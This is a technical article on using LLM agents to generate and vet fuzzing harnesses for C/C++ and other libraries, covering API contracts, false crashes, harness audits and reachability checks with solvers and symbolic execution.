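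Documentation, including comments in public headers, is the best evidence of a function's contract because callers and implementers can both rely on it. If a manual permits an argument and the function crashes on it, the library is at fault, whatever its code assumes. *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (2026) describes VISTAFUZZ, which uses a language model to convert each function's documentation and signature into a list of types, ranges, default values and relations between parameters. It does this once per function and reuses the list in all later tests. But documentation is often incomplete, and internal functions may have none.

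The next step is to read the checks and assertions in the code. The line `if (size < 4) return -1;` shows that `read_record` handles short files, so a harness may pass them. An assertion records something the developers believe is already true at that point. A harness that trips one has usually broken a precondition, unless data from an entry point can trip it too. Release builds often leave assertions out, so an assertion is better evidence of what the developers expected than of what the finished program prevents.

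Existing call sites show what documentation tends to omit, such as who allocates an object and who frees it. They can be the most important evidence for an internal function, because the project normally contains every caller, and whether a crash is reachable depends on what those callers guarantee. For a public function, they are only a sample of the possible uses, so even if three callers in the project all pass 0 as a flag, other values may still be legal.

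Tests are useful for learning the order of calls and how to clean up, but they rank last because developers also write tests that misuse functions on purpose, such as the LLVM test that reads past the end of an array. However, a test that passes a null pointer and expects an error code is almost as good as documentation, because it shows that the developers intend to support that call.

An agent needs the rules for every function the harness calls. Amusuo and colleagues examined 20 crashes that occurred although the agents had a list of rules for the target function. Twelve were in another function that the harness called and four were deeper in the code. Three happened because the list was incomplete. In one of these, a callback supplied by the harness freed a pointer that something else freed again, and the list had no rule about what callbacks may do. The researchers suggest fetching rules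 while the agent writes the harness, which would take more time and money. *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) takes this approach, letting agents query documentation, source code and the call graph whenever a question comes up.

### Learning the rules from headers alone

Some libraries have little documentation and few examples. Sherman and Nagy (2025), in *No Harness, No Problem*, built a tool for this situation, OGHarn, which doesn't use a language model. It reads only a C library's headers and sorts the functions into four groups:

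- initialisers, which it recognises by "init" in the name;
- data entry points, which take a buffer or a file name;
- processors, which work on the objects that entry points return;
- auxiliary functions, which create other arguments, such as an empty reader object.

C libraries often follow the same conventions for accepting input and naming initialisers. Among 281 C libraries on OSS-Fuzz, 262 accept data as a buffer or file name. Of the 77 that need an initialiser, 71 have one with "init" in its name.

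OGHarn then builds a harness one call at a time, trying different arguments and adding checks on returned values. After each change it compiles the harness and runs it with sanitizers on 5 to 11 sample files, some valid and some damaged. It discards the change if the harness doesn't compile or if any file makes it crash. It also discards the change if valid files don't run more of the library's code than damaged ones, because a misused library often rejects everything early. This trial and error finds rules that nobody wrote down. The method can miss a rule if breaking it causes trouble only on unusual inputs, and it throws away harnesses that hit a real bug on a sample file.

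Sherman and Nagy compared it with Hopper, an earlier tool that also learns by trying calls but had weaker safeguards. On 20 libraries, Hopper found 10 real bugs and 54 false ones. Of the false ones, 45 came from invalid data or arguments, 6 from calls in the wrong order and 3 from faulty initialisation. In one example from the geometry library libGEOS, Hopper's harness tried to combine shapes into a collection, didn't check for the null pointer that signalled failure, and crashed when it used one of the shapes again. Sherman and Nagy attribute the crash to the missing null check. The call also gives the number of shapes as six when there is only one, so the check alone wouldn't have made the harness correct.

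OGHarn found 41 bugs with no false positives. Developers confirmed all 41 and had fixed 40 when the paper appeared. In exchange, OGHarn tested many libraries less thoroughly, with a median of 0.69 times Hopper's code coverage. It also can't handle most client-server libraries, or libraries such as libpng that expect callers to fill in a structure themselves. An agent that can read the source and documentation has fewer of these limits, but it could still easily adopt OGHarn's trial runs on valid files.

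### Unwritten rules and rules the code contradicts

OGHarn's record of no false crashes depends partly on how Sherman and Nagy judged another libGEOS case. The function `RelatePatternMatch` expects two nine-character strings. An OGHarn harness broke this rule by passing a longer first string, and the function crashed. Because the library did check the length of the second string, Sherman and Nagy concluded that the developers had meant to check both. The developers fixed the bug after receiving the report. A check on one argument is good evidence that the library is responsible for checking the other. Without that check, the crash would have looked much more like misuse.

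The agent should handle other contradictions the same way. For example, if a manual allows names of 100 characters but the code has room for only 64, the agent should record both limits and keep testing names longer than 64 characters, because the mismatch may be the bug. If it adopts the smaller limit without recording the mismatch, its harness will skip the names that could trigger the bug.

When a rule is unwritten, it helps to separate what a function needs from what its callers guarantee. `copy_name` needs `n` to be at most 64 in both versions, but `read_record` guarantees this only in version A. An agent that listed only "n is at most 64" would write a harness for `copy_name` that never crashes and would miss the bug in version B.

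### Writing the results down for the agent

Sheng and colleagues have one agent research the rules and pass a report to the agent that writes the harness. Each entry pairs a claim with the file and line that support it, so the first agent can't easily invent rules. For the function `createFromRules` in ICU, a library for handling text in many languages, one entry gives the rule that the caller must delete the returned object on success and has nothing to delete on failure, with a test that does this as evidence. Another entry lists the pointers that the object frees when deleted. The resulting harness found a real bug there. When construction stopped early, ICU freed pointers that it had never set.

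Without the report, the number of harnesses that compiled and ran some of the library's code fell from 96 to 83 out of 100. This measure doesn't show how many false crashes the report prevented. Amusuo and colleagues found that giving agents the list of rules raised the share of harnesses that followed every rule from 38.9% to 63.1%. Every agent that edits the harness also needs the list. One of the 20 crashes they examined came from an agent whose suggestion for better coverage broke a rule.

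For the record library, the notes could look like the table below, with line numbers from version A of `record.c`. The table includes `copy_name`, although it isn't an entry point, because `read_record` has to guarantee its preconditions. The rows for these two functions are the same for version B, where comparing the last one with the check on line 20 would expose the bug.

| Entry point | Argument | Controller | Condition | Source of the condition |
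|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_record` | `data`, the pointer | the calling program | points to `size` readable bytes | public comment, line 13 |
| `read_record` | `size` | the calling program, which must use the file's true length; an attacker can choose how long the file is | equals the number of bytes at `data`; may be zero | public comment, line 13; check on line 17 |
| `read_record` | the bytes at `data` | whoever made the file, so an attacker if the program opens strangers' files | none | no rule in the comment; the function checks the file itself, lines 17–20 |
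| `read_record` | n, the length field in those bytes | whoever made the file | none; any 32-bit value | declared type, line 16; checks on lines 19–20 |
| none; `read_record` calls `copy_name` | `src` | `read_record` | points to at least n readable bytes | unwritten; `memcpy` on line 9 |
| none; `read_record` calls `copy_name` | `n` | whoever made the file, within the limits `read_record` enforces | at most 64 | unwritten; size of the buffer on line 8 |

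## Writing a harness that keeps to the contract

An agent that has a complete list of rules can still write a harness that breaks one of them. FuzzingBrain proposes four principles that a harness should meet before anyone relies on its crashes. Its developers consider the usual tests, that a harness compiles and survives a minute of fuzzing, necessary but not enough to show that it uses the library correctly. Trail of Bits, a security company, warns in *harness-writing*, its instructions for coding agents, that a poor harness can miss entire subsystems or produce crashes that nobody can reproduce.

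### The four principles

FuzzingBrain's principles are:

- The harness's own code has no bugs, such as memory leaks or data left over from an earlier input.
- The harness follows the library's rules on arguments, order of calls and cleanup.
- The harness respects the library's security boundary, so any crash it causes can also occur through public functions.
- The harness tests a worthwhile entry point, meaning one that leads to the code of interest and to operations that could corrupt memory.

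Sheng and colleagues define each principle formally. For the library's rules, the definition concerns the order of calls and doesn't mention crashes. For each function, they look at the calls related to it, such as those that create its arguments or clean up afterwards, and ignore all others. The remaining sequence must be one that the library allows. For `rec_title` in the record library, the allowed sequences are:

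```
rec_open (rec_title)* rec_close
```

The star means zero or more times. A harness that calls `rec_close` and then `rec_title` breaks the rule even if nothing crashes.

Nobody can write down every allowed sequence for a real library, so Sheng and colleagues use sixteen practical checks instead. Eight concern the harness's own code and eight concern the library's rules. For twelve of them, an agent can write an input meant to expose the fault and run the harness on it. It settles the other four by reading the code or the call graph. These checks matter most for false crashes:

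| Check | What the harness must do | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Resource leaks | release everything it allocated, on every path out | a leak report that blames the library |
| Stale state | keep nothing from one input to the next | a crash that disappears when someone reruns the input alone |
| Buffer safety | pass true sizes and terminate its strings | a read past the end of a buffer inside the library |
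| Initialisation | call the required setup functions first | a crash on memory that nobody has set |
| Parameters | give each argument the right type, range, owner and lifetime | an access through an invalid pointer |
| Lifecycle | create, configure, use and destroy each object in that order | a use of freed memory, or a second attempt to free it |
| Return values | check for failure before using a result | a crash on a null pointer |

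For the record library, a harness that passes these checks could look like this, assuming that the header promises a non-null title for every open file:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    rec_file *f = rec_open(data, size);
    if (f == NULL) return 0;                  /* malformed file */
    volatile size_t length = strlen(rec_title(f));
    (void)length;
    rec_close(f);
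    return 0;
}
```

`strlen` reads the title until it finds a terminator, so AddressSanitizer can catch a title that lacks one. Another of the sixteen checks requires a harness to return early if the input is shorter than the function's minimum, but it doesn't apply here because `rec_open` must handle files of any length.

Sometimes a harness needs only one more call to keep to the contract. In the FlatBuffers case mentioned earlier, `flexbuffers::GetRoot` crashed on a one-byte buffer, and it was unclear whether callers had to verify the buffer first. According to FuzzingBrain's *Three Gates Before We File*, the project's documentation tells callers to do so for untrusted data, so a harness that skips verification breaks the contract. FuzzingBrain added the verification call to its own harnesses and reported only the crashes that still occurred. In one of these, a buffer passed verification,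 but `ToString` read past the end of a four-byte allocation. A maintainer confirmed the bug within days and proposed a stricter verification step.

To choose an entry point, Sheng and colleagues have a model propose features worth testing and rank them with a score from the call graph:

$$\text{danger}(f) = \sum_{g} \frac{\text{unsafe}(g)}{d(f,g)}$$

The sum covers every function g that the entry point f can reach within 20 calls. The term unsafe(g) is the number of pointer accesses and memory operations such as `memcpy` in g, and d(f,g) is the number of calls it takes to get from f to g. A function with six such operations adds 6 to the score if f calls it directly, but only 2 if it is three calls away. The system keeps the five best candidates for each project. On five projects, the researchers also tested the next five candidates. These 25 extra harnesses found two cases of excessive memory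 use but no new memory corruption.

### When a harness may call internal functions

Under the security boundary principle, FuzzingBrain favors functions from public headers because their checks are part of what the library provides. It allows a call to an internal function if the crash also occurs through public functions, or if the author is certain that the data passed in matches what a public function would have produced at that point. The author has to explain the choice and attach evidence.

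In the earlier libpng example, `png_handle_IHDR` relies on a read state that libpng prepares before calling it, so a harness that calls the function directly has to build that state itself. If no PNG file can produce the same state, maintainers usually close the report as not reproducible from the public API. The agent can avoid this by putting its bytes into a PNG file and reading the file with libpng's public functions.

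Failing to reproduce the crash proves much less, because there may be no file that can cause it or the agent may not have searched for long enough. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis can't determine which is true. Their system uses the call graph, which shows whether a path exists from a public function to the crashing code but not whether any input causes the crash.

FuzzingBrain doesn't let a language model make this decision alone. Its developers say that a general-purpose model without the project's context gives different reasons on each run and tends to reject anything that looks internal, so an experienced reviewer decides the borderline cases. Anyone running an agent can at least give it the project's security policy, though its answers may still be inconsistent.

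### An audit of harnesses already in use

To test the principles, FuzzingBrain audited 586 harnesses from 70 C and C++ projects on OSS-Fuzz. People wrote most of them, usually the projects' maintainers or senior contributors, and the harnesses had run for years. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied the sixteen checks to each harness and wrote inputs to expose any faults. When it found one, it rewrote the harness and compared the two versions in 60-second runs. It submitted the repair only if the new harness covered at least as much code as the old one. After five failed attempts, it dropped the finding as a mistake. The audit cost about $720.

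It found 53 violations in 28 projects, and FuzzingBrain sent the maintainers a fix for each one. The maintainers confirmed 45 violations (85%) and had merged 35 of those fixes when the results appeared. Another report, not counted in the 53, was wrong. The agent had assumed a stricter contract than the real one and added checks for null pointers to a harness for elfutils, a set of tools for program files, but a maintainer explained that the functions accept null pointers.

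FuzzingBrain's team designed the principles, ran the audit and counted the violations. The maintainers' replies are independent evidence for 45 of the violations, though a maintainer might accept a harmless improvement without thinking the old harness was broken. But the limit of five attempts may have excluded real faults that the agent couldn't repair. The team also cautions that finding nothing in the other 42 projects doesn't prove their harnesses correct.

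The 14 harnesses with false crashes belong to eight projects, including the image library gdk-pixbuf and the DNS server Unbound, and their repairs are all among the 35 that were merged. FuzzingBrain reports that none of the 14 had set off a sanitizer in production. The claim that they would have led to false reports therefore rests on the audit's own runs.

Sheng and colleagues list a cause for every merged repair. Among the 14, a bug in the harness's own code contributed to 12 and a broken library rule to 6 (4 harnesses had both). For all 35, the numbers are 29 and 13. The researchers still call broken library rules the dominant failure for both human and AI authors, and cite the audit as evidence. That may be right for AI-written harnesses, but in the merged repairs to these mostly human-written ones, bugs in the harness's own code were more common. The labels are also somewhat arbitrary,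 since the paper lists a fault in a libyaml harness as a bug in the harness's code, whereas FuzzingBrain's post lists it as a broken library rule.

### Testing a new harness before trusting it

To generate harnesses, FuzzingBrain applies the principles in the opposite order, starting with the entry point and writing the code last. Its developers say that a model that has already written a harness sticks to that code and no longer describes the rules accurately. They give no measurements for this, but doing the research first takes little extra work.

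Once the harness compiles, the agent tries to break it. It sets a breakpoint on the target function in a debugger and runs the harness to see whether the input reaches it. It also runs the harness with sanitizers on inputs meant to defeat one particular check, such as two different inputs in a row to expose stale state. If there is a crash, the agent decides whether the harness or the library is at fault, then either repairs the harness or prepares a report on the library.

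Sheng and colleagues measured what these attacks contribute by removing them and regenerating harnesses for the same 100 cases. The number of harnesses that compiled and ran some of the library's code fell from 96 to 84. The 12 lost harnesses all compiled and ran but never reached their target. In another experiment, they gave five models the principles only as a written checklist, along with a tool for reading code. The best model produced 79 working harnesses, even with several attempts to fix compiler errors. A checklist in an agent's prompt is therefore a poor substitute for letting the agent run the harness.

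The agent that wrote the harness also decides whether the harness or the library caused a crash, which remains a weakness. If it wrongly attributes a library bug to the harness, it will change the harness until the bug no longer appears. This could have happened with any of the 44 crashes that Sheng and colleagues' system attributed to its own harnesses. The system didn't report those crashes, so no maintainer could have noticed a mistake.

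The Chromium results mentioned earlier (472 harnesses, 30 reports filed and 52 candidates dropped) come from this process. FuzzingBrain's post on harness generation adds some details:

- Maintainers hadn't yet decided on 11 reports, including 8 older ones still under review.
- The 52 dropped candidates include crashes that didn't recur reliably, duplicates of bugs already filed, and faults in the harness that earlier checks had missed. The post gives no number for each group, so 52 is not a count of false crashes.
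- FuzzingBrain says the harness was correct in all 3 reports that maintainers returned as false, and the disagreement was about the project's threat model.

The post describes only one of the three false reports. It concerned V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which can start from a saved snapshot of its state. A harness passed a damaged snapshot to a public function, and V8 used memory it had already freed. V8's security policy excludes attacks that depend on controlling the snapshot. FuzzingBrain concludes that essentially none of its filed reports came from faulty harnesses, but this conclusion is premature while 11 reports are still open.

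In one group of bugs, the software under test broke another library's contract. Openscreen, Chromium's code for streaming to Cast devices, has several parsers for JSON messages. Harnesses for three of these parsers crashed in the same way. Each parser checked that a value was not empty, then looked up a field in it by name. If the value was a list or a string instead of an object, the lookup broke a precondition of jsoncpp, the library that reads the JSON, and jsoncpp stopped the program.

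The harnesses could legitimately send such messages, because the parsers have to handle whatever arrives. The crash happened in jsoncpp, but openscreen caused it by breaking jsoncpp's contract. Google fixed all three parsers with one change. An agent that dismisses every crash caused by a broken precondition would have missed these bugs.

The contract can also help in choosing what a harness should vary. For libaom, a video library, the research step identified which settings a program may change while encoding a video. The harness changed those settings partway through, and the encoder ran past the end of a heap buffer within a minute.

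### Giving the agent a list of constraints

Amusuo and colleagues tested how much the lists of rules described earlier, which they call constraints, help the agents in OSS-Fuzz-Gen. Their paper includes the list for LibRaw's `crxDecodePlane` but no corrected harness. One of the rules is that `crxLoadRaw` must initialise the image object. The easiest way to follow the rules is probably to have the harness open a photograph through LibRaw's public functions, which turns the bottom-up test into a top-down one.

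The researchers ran OSS-Fuzz-Gen on all 1,555 functions with and without the lists. The system could improve each harness over five rounds, fuzzing it for five minutes each time. With the lists, many more harnesses followed every rule, as mentioned earlier, but the number of crashes hardly changed:

| Set of functions | Crashes without constraints | Crashes with constraints | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
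| 1 (510 functions) | 1,858 | 1,810 | 2.6% |
| 2 (510 functions) | 1,577 | 1,450 | 8.1% |
| 3 (535 functions) | 1,645 | 1,575 | 4.3% |
| All 1,555 functions | 5,080 | 4,835 | 4.8% |

The paper reports a total reduction of 15.0% because it adds the percentages of the three sets. Calculated from the crash counts, the reduction is 4.8%. The same row also adds the code coverage of the sets, giving 62.3% without constraints and 61.4% with them. The correct averages are about 20.8% and 20.5%, so the harnesses explored almost as much code with the constraints as without them. The share of crashes that OSS-Fuzz-Gen labelled as false stayed at about 70%.

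Amusuo and colleagues measured how well harnesses followed the constraints only in set 1, where the share that satisfied all of them rose by 24 percentage points but crashes fell by just 2.6%. One reason is that breaking a single constraint can cause a false crash, and 37% of the harnesses still broke at least one. The share of compliant harnesses is also uncertain, because the model that wrote the harnesses also judged whether they complied.

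False crashes probably persisted mainly because the lists covered too little of the harness. Of the 20 remaining crashes that the researchers examined, 16 were outside the target function. But OSS-Fuzz-Gen had labelled ten of the 20 as real bugs and ten as false. Even a perfect list shouldn't prevent the real ones, so the sample doesn't show exactly why the false ones persisted.

The lists are still worth having because each adds only about 2 cents in model fees to a harness that otherwise costs 86 cents. The research step in Sheng and colleagues' system comes closer to covering every call in the harness, but nobody has compared how many false crashes the two approaches prevent.

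### Harnesses that hide bugs

Amusuo and colleagues warn that constraints strict enough to prevent every false crash could also hide real bugs. For example, an agent that wants to keep `copy_name` safe could write this harness for `read_record`:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    uint32_t n;
    if (size < 4 || size > 4096) return 0;
    memcpy(&n, data, 4);
    if (n > 64) return 0;              /* keep copy_name safe */
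    read_record(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

This harness can't find the bug in version B because it discards every file with n above 64. A breakpoint in `copy_name` wouldn't reveal the problem, since the harness compiles, never crashes and still reaches that function. An attacker chooses n, and `read_record` is supposed to reject bad values. A harness should enforce only the rules the caller must follow, such as passing the true size.

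Removing the check on n wouldn't be enough, because the harness also rejects any file above 4,096 bytes. In version B, the limit fails only when n is 65,536 or more, so the smallest file that overflows the buffer has 65,540 bytes. LibFuzzer also applies a 4,096-byte limit by default if it starts without sample files, so even a correct harness would miss this bug unless someone raised the maximum length. Generated harnesses in Sheng and colleagues' experiments had much higher size limits, such as 4 MB for the image library libwebp.

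A harness can also follow every rule and still test less of the library than it could. For the WebAssembly toolkit wabt, the human-written harness always used the default options. The generated one let the fuzzer switch each optional feature on or off, which the library allows, and covered about 8 percentage points more of the code. For HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display, the human-written harness treats the input as a series of commands for more than ten functions. The generated one uses a single fixed setting and covered 4.2 percentage points less.

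Mistakes in a harness can hide bugs as well. FuzzingBrain's main example is the harness for libyaml, a library that reads and writes the YAML data format. The harness was supposed to read a file as a series of events, write the events back out, read the result and compare the two. It saved a copy of each event with the helper `copy_event`, which returns 1 on success. Slightly shortened, the code was:

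```c
if (copy_event(&saved[count++], &event)) {   /* 1 means success */
    yaml_event_delete(&event);
    goto cleanup;
}
yaml_emitter_emit(&emitter, &event);         /* writes the event */
```

The harness wrongly treated a return value of 1 from `copy_event` as a failure, so it stopped after copying the first event of every valid file and never ran the code that writes YAML. It didn't crash, and coverage of the reading code still grew, so the mistake went unnoticed for years. FuzzingBrain fixed it by adding an exclamation mark before `copy_event`. In 60-second runs, the number of code edges covered (jumps from one block of code to another) rose from 166 to 2,479.

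Other harnesses in the audit had similar problems. One for HarfBuzz read the pointer to its input instead of the input itself, and adding one character to the harness code raised coverage 29-fold. One for the graphics library cairo called two functions meant only for PDF output while drawing an ordinary image. This put the image into an error state, so cairo skipped the drawing code the harness was meant to test.

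An agent may also dismiss a real bug if it runs its PoC through such a harness and sees no crash. Before relying on a clean run, the agent should pass in a valid file and check with a breakpoint that execution reaches the suspected line. On the libyaml harness, a breakpoint on `yaml_emitter_emit` would have exposed the mistake.

Two repairs in the audit revealed real library bugs. A harness for OpenSSL, an encryption library, made its calls in the wrong order, so the encryption code never ran. After FuzzingBrain corrected the order, the fuzzer found within seconds that OpenSSL's code for DES, an old cipher, read past the end of a buffer on the stack. The bug was more than 25 years old, and OpenSSL has fixed it.

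FuzzingBrain says every harness that ever took this path had made the same mistake, but its audit covered only 30 OpenSSL harnesses. Others may have made the calls correctly and missed the bug for another reason. The second library was tidy-html5, which cleans up web pages. Its harness left out a call to `tidyCleanAndRepair`, the function that does the cleaning. Adding the call exposed a memory leak in the library.

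## Checking from the code whether a crash is reachable

When a harness crashes an inner function, the agent can read the code between that function and the entry points to check whether outside input could cause the same crash. One working input proves that a crash is reachable. Dismissing a crash is harder because, as Li and colleagues point out, it means ruling out every execution that could trigger it. If the crash still looks possible, the agent has to build an input that triggers it.

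### Combining the conditions

The method has four steps:

1. State the crash condition, which describes all argument values that make the function fail.
2. List every call site of the function, then the call sites of its callers, and so on up to the entry points.
3. For each call site, collect the conditions that must hold for execution to get there and the values that the caller passes.
4. Check whether the crash condition and the callers' conditions can all hold together.

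The PoC for `copy_name` used n = 100, but any n > 64 triggers the crash because the buffer holds 64 bytes. `read_record` rejects a length of 100 in both versions of the library, so an agent that only checked whether a file could supply that value would wrongly conclude that the crash is unreachable in version B.

The only call site is line 21 of `read_record`, which is an entry point, so the search ends there. Execution gets to that line only if the file has at least four bytes, n is at most `size - 4`, and n passes the limit check. A long enough file meets the conditions on size for any n, so the result depends on the limit check. In version A, the crash requires

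$$n > 64 \quad\text{and}\quad n \le 64$$

No number satisfies both, so the crash is unreachable. In version B, the conversion to 16 bits keeps only the remainder after dividing n by 65,536, so the crash requires

$$n > 64 \quad\text{and}\quad n \bmod 65{,}536 \le 64$$

Lengths from 65,536 to 65,600 pass the check because they leave remainders from 0 to 64 when divided by 65,536. So do the 65 lengths starting at each higher multiple of 65,536, up to the largest 32-bit number.

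`copy_name` also fails if `src` points to fewer than n readable bytes. `read_record` passes `data + 4` as `src` after checking that n is at most `size - 4`, so there are enough bytes as long as the calling program gave the true size. The API contract requires the true size, so it belongs in the list of conditions too.

A solver can do the last step. Z3, a widely used one, takes a set of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist:

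```python
from z3 import *

n    = BitVec("n", 32)
size = BitVec("size", 64)

crash   = UGT(n, 64)                       # copy_name overflows
common  = And(UGE(size, 4), ULE(ZeroExt(32, n), size - 4))
limit_a = ULE(n, 64)                       # version A
limit_b = ULE(Extract(15, 0, n), 64)       # version B

solve(crash, common, limit_a)
solve(crash, common, limit_b)
```

The functions beginning with U compare unsigned numbers, and `Extract(15, 0, n)` keeps the lowest 16 bits, as the C code does. For version A, the program prints `no solution`. For version B, it prints a length and a file size that meet every condition. If the agent leaves out the 16-bit conversion when it writes the conditions, the two versions look identical and Z3 finds no solution for version B either.

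### Functions with several callers

A function often has more than one caller, and each caller may rule out different crashes. Muralee, Cherupattamoolayil and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive Bottom-Up Testing*, describe Griller, a system that automates the method, and explain it with an invented server program. Two of its functions, shortened and with some names changed, are:

```c
int add_elem(struct pool *p, const char *buf, unsigned size)
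{
    if (p->avail) {
        p->buf = malloc(p->size);
        if (p->buf) memcpy(p->buf, buf, size);
    }
    return 0;
}

int process_req(enum rtype kind, uint32_t slot, char *body, uint32_t len)
{
    if (slot >= POOL_SIZE) return -1;
    GP[slot].size = len;
    if (kind == UPDATE) add_elem(&GP[slot], body, len);
    if (kind == NEW)    add_elem(&GP[slot], "HDR", 3);
    return 0;
}
```

A third function, `handle_req`, reads a request from the network into a buffer on its own stack. It passes that buffer and its length to `process_req`. Calling `add_elem` directly with random arguments produces four different crashes, and the callers rule out three of them:

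| Crash in `add_elem` | Condition | `UPDATE` call | `NEW` call | After adding `handle_req` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reads through a null `p` | `p` is null | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| writes past the end of `p->buf` | `p->size` is less than `size` | impossible, as both equal `len` | possible if `len` is less than 3 | possible if the request has one or two bytes |
| reads through a null `buf` | `buf` is null | possible | impossible | impossible, as the buffer is on the stack |
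| reads past the end of `buf` | `buf` holds fewer than `size` bytes | possible | impossible | impossible, as the length never exceeds the buffer |

The remaining crash is a real bug. If a new request contains one or two bytes, the program allocates that many bytes, then copies three bytes into that space. An agent that stopped at `process_req` would also have reported two unreachable crashes.

A missing call site is more dangerous because it can lead an agent to dismiss a real bug. Call-graph tools often miss calls through function pointers, so Griller assumes that such a call can reach any function whose address the program stores somewhere and whose signature fits the call. With this rule it found 165 of the 166 caller-callee pairs that its benchmark required, compared with 128 without it. A checking agent in *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) is likewise told to look for callbacks, handlers and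 functions stored in structures before accepting a static analysis result that a function is unreachable. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports that when models trace the paths themselves, the paths remain unreliable for complex control flow, and the errors carry over into the verdict.

The conditions can also depend on build options. In one of Li and colleagues' kernel warnings, the suspicious operation ran only if a helper function returned true. A build option selects between two versions of that helper, one that returns true and one that returns false. The option was off in the Android build that the researchers analyzed, so the operation could never run. An agent should record which build its verdict covers, since another vendor may switch the option on.

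Named constants can cause similar trouble. In another warning, one constant limited a count and a differently named one gave the size of the array. GPT-5.4 mini noticed that it had to compare the two but never looked up their values. Both were 18, so the code was safe.

### An agent that reads the callers

Amusuo and colleagues had an agent do this work by reading and reasoning, without a solver. The agent received the stack trace, the crash log and another agent's explanation of the cause, and it could search the project's source code. Its instructions followed nearly the same steps as above. It had to support its verdict with source code and, for each crash it dismissed, recommend changes to the harness, which OSS-Fuzz-Gen used in its next attempt.

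As mentioned earlier, the agent dismissed 1,696 of the 2,785 crashes that OSS-Fuzz-Gen's own filter had blamed on the software under test. That left 1,089 for people to read. The researchers didn't measure how many of the 1,696 were real bugs, but they reviewed 20 of the agent's analyses by hand. They considered 10 reliable, meaning that the agent had followed the steps and supported every claim with code. Four of these 10 concerned real bugs, which the researchers were reporting to the projects. They found these errors in the other 10:

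- The agent placed the crash in the wrong location (5 analyses).
- It didn't consider all the call sites (2).
- It misidentified the root cause (1).
- It misidentified the conditions that caused the crash (1).
- It reasoned incorrectly about whether the callers' checks ruled the crash out (1).

Most of the mistakes about location and cause came from the other agent's explanation. An agent that starts with the wrong crash condition can read every caller correctly and still get the wrong answer, so it should work out the condition from the trace and the code. The review doesn't show how often the verdicts were correct, because a flawed analysis can reach the right verdict by luck. With only 20 analyses, the true share of reliable ones could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

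Amusuo and colleagues also ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes. All three verdicts agreed for 137 crashes (68%). The agent called 130 crashes infeasible all three times and 6 feasible all three times, and the paper doesn't explain the remaining one. Citing earlier research, the researchers treat consistency as a sign of accuracy, but an agent that ignored the code and answered "infeasible" at random 87% of the time would also give three "infeasible" verdicts for about 65% of crashes, the same share as in the experiment. Only 6 of the roughly 70 crashes that received at least one "feasible" verdict received three, so a single "feasible" verdict from this agent was weak evidence that the crash was reachable.

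Of the ten disagreements the researchers examined, nine concerned usage or reachability and one concerned the root cause. In one of the ten, the code crashed when a user-controlled variable was zero. One run called the crash feasible because the user controls the variable, while another assumed that users would never set it to zero. Recording beforehand who controls each argument would settle cases like this.

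The wording of the instructions mattered even more. Replacing the detailed steps with a simple description of the task changed the results for 60% of the 200 crashes. The agent searched the code about as often with either prompt (6.9 and 6.2 tool calls on average). The researchers didn't determine which prompt gave the better verdicts.

The check adds about 6 cents in model fees per harness. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may well give better verdicts.

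The agent's dismissal of the `flexbuffers::GetRoot` crash was reasonable but incomplete. As described earlier, the agent relied on the verification step in `flatc`, which other programs can bypass. For those programs, the dismissal is justified only by the documented rule that callers must verify untrusted data, which the agent didn't mention.

In the record library, this kind of reasoning would miss a vulnerability. Suppose the command-line tool `recdump` refused files larger than 60,000 bytes. No file could then trigger version B's bug through `recdump`, because the overflow needs at least 65,540 bytes. But a mail client that calls `read_record` directly would still be exposed, despite breaking no rule.

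### Symbolic execution

Griller uses symbolic execution instead of a language model. This technique runs code on symbols such as n rather than particular numbers and records the conditions under which each path runs. Griller first fuzzes the inner function and replays each crashing input in KLEE, a symbolic execution engine, to obtain the crash condition. For each caller, it generates another harness and fuzzes it until an input reaches the call. It then records the conditions and arguments at the call and uses the Z3 solver to check whether they are compatible with the crash condition. If they are, Griller moves up to the next caller and repeats the check until it reaches `main`.

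Muralee and colleagues tested Griller on 48 known vulnerabilities in five open-source projects, mostly tools that read image files. They told it which functions were vulnerable. It triggered 37 of the vulnerabilities by calling those functions directly and confirmed 28, but it also reported 6 false ones. The errors all came from incomplete searches:

| How far Griller traced the crash | Real | False |
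|---|---|---|
| all the way to `main` | 15 | 0 |
| part of the way | 13 | 6 |

The 6 false crashes were possible in the part of the call chain Griller had searched, but not from `main`. Griller labels partial results separately, and an agent's report should do the same. The perfect score for complete searches is encouraging, but it comes from only 15 cases.

The researchers then ran Griller on three programs without existing harnesses and found 6 unknown vulnerabilities, and the maintainers have patched 4 of them. One was in Pacman, the Arch Linux package manager. Pacman reads a length from another process, adds 1 and allocates that much memory. If the length is the largest possible 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 0, and Pacman then reads up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into a block allocated with a size of 0.

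Griller can also misclassify a reachable crash as impossible. In the image tool ffjpeg, `main` loads a JPEG file and passes the result to `jfif_decode`. Griller's fuzzer produced mostly invalid files, for which the loader returns a null pointer, and `jfif_decode` stops immediately when given one. The recorded conditions therefore contradicted any crash deeper in the function, although a valid file could reach that code. Muralee and colleagues checked 100 of Griller's "impossible" results and found a real contradiction in each. But this shows only that the solver's results were correct for the paths it received, which may not include every path in the program.

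Symbolic execution also needs far more computing time and engineering than an agent that reads code. Griller has about 58,000 lines of code, and it fuzzed each function and each caller for 30 minutes to 3 hours on a machine with 128 cores. KLEE doesn't support floating-point arithmetic, and Griller can't reliably turn its result into an input for the program. Amusuo and colleagues chose an agent partly because they consider such techniques too complex to use across many projects.

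### Leaving the verdict to a program analyzer

EVIDENT, a system Li and colleagues built for kernel drivers, starts from a static analysis warning rather than a crash. A language model writes the harness, but the decision comes from Eva, the analyzer introduced earlier. If Eva finds no error in the harness, none of the harness's inputs can cause one.

But Eva analyzes the harness, not the kernel, so a bad harness can hide a real bug. EVIDENT therefore checks each harness for three mistakes:

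- The harness restricts an attacker's number before calling the driver. One harness returned early when an index was too large, which removed the values that could cause the error.
- The analysis never gets to the reported operation. One harness created an object with the wrong layout, and the analysis broke off before the code in question.
- The harness skips part of the reported route. One left a callback empty, so the driver used a fallback that bypassed some of the code.

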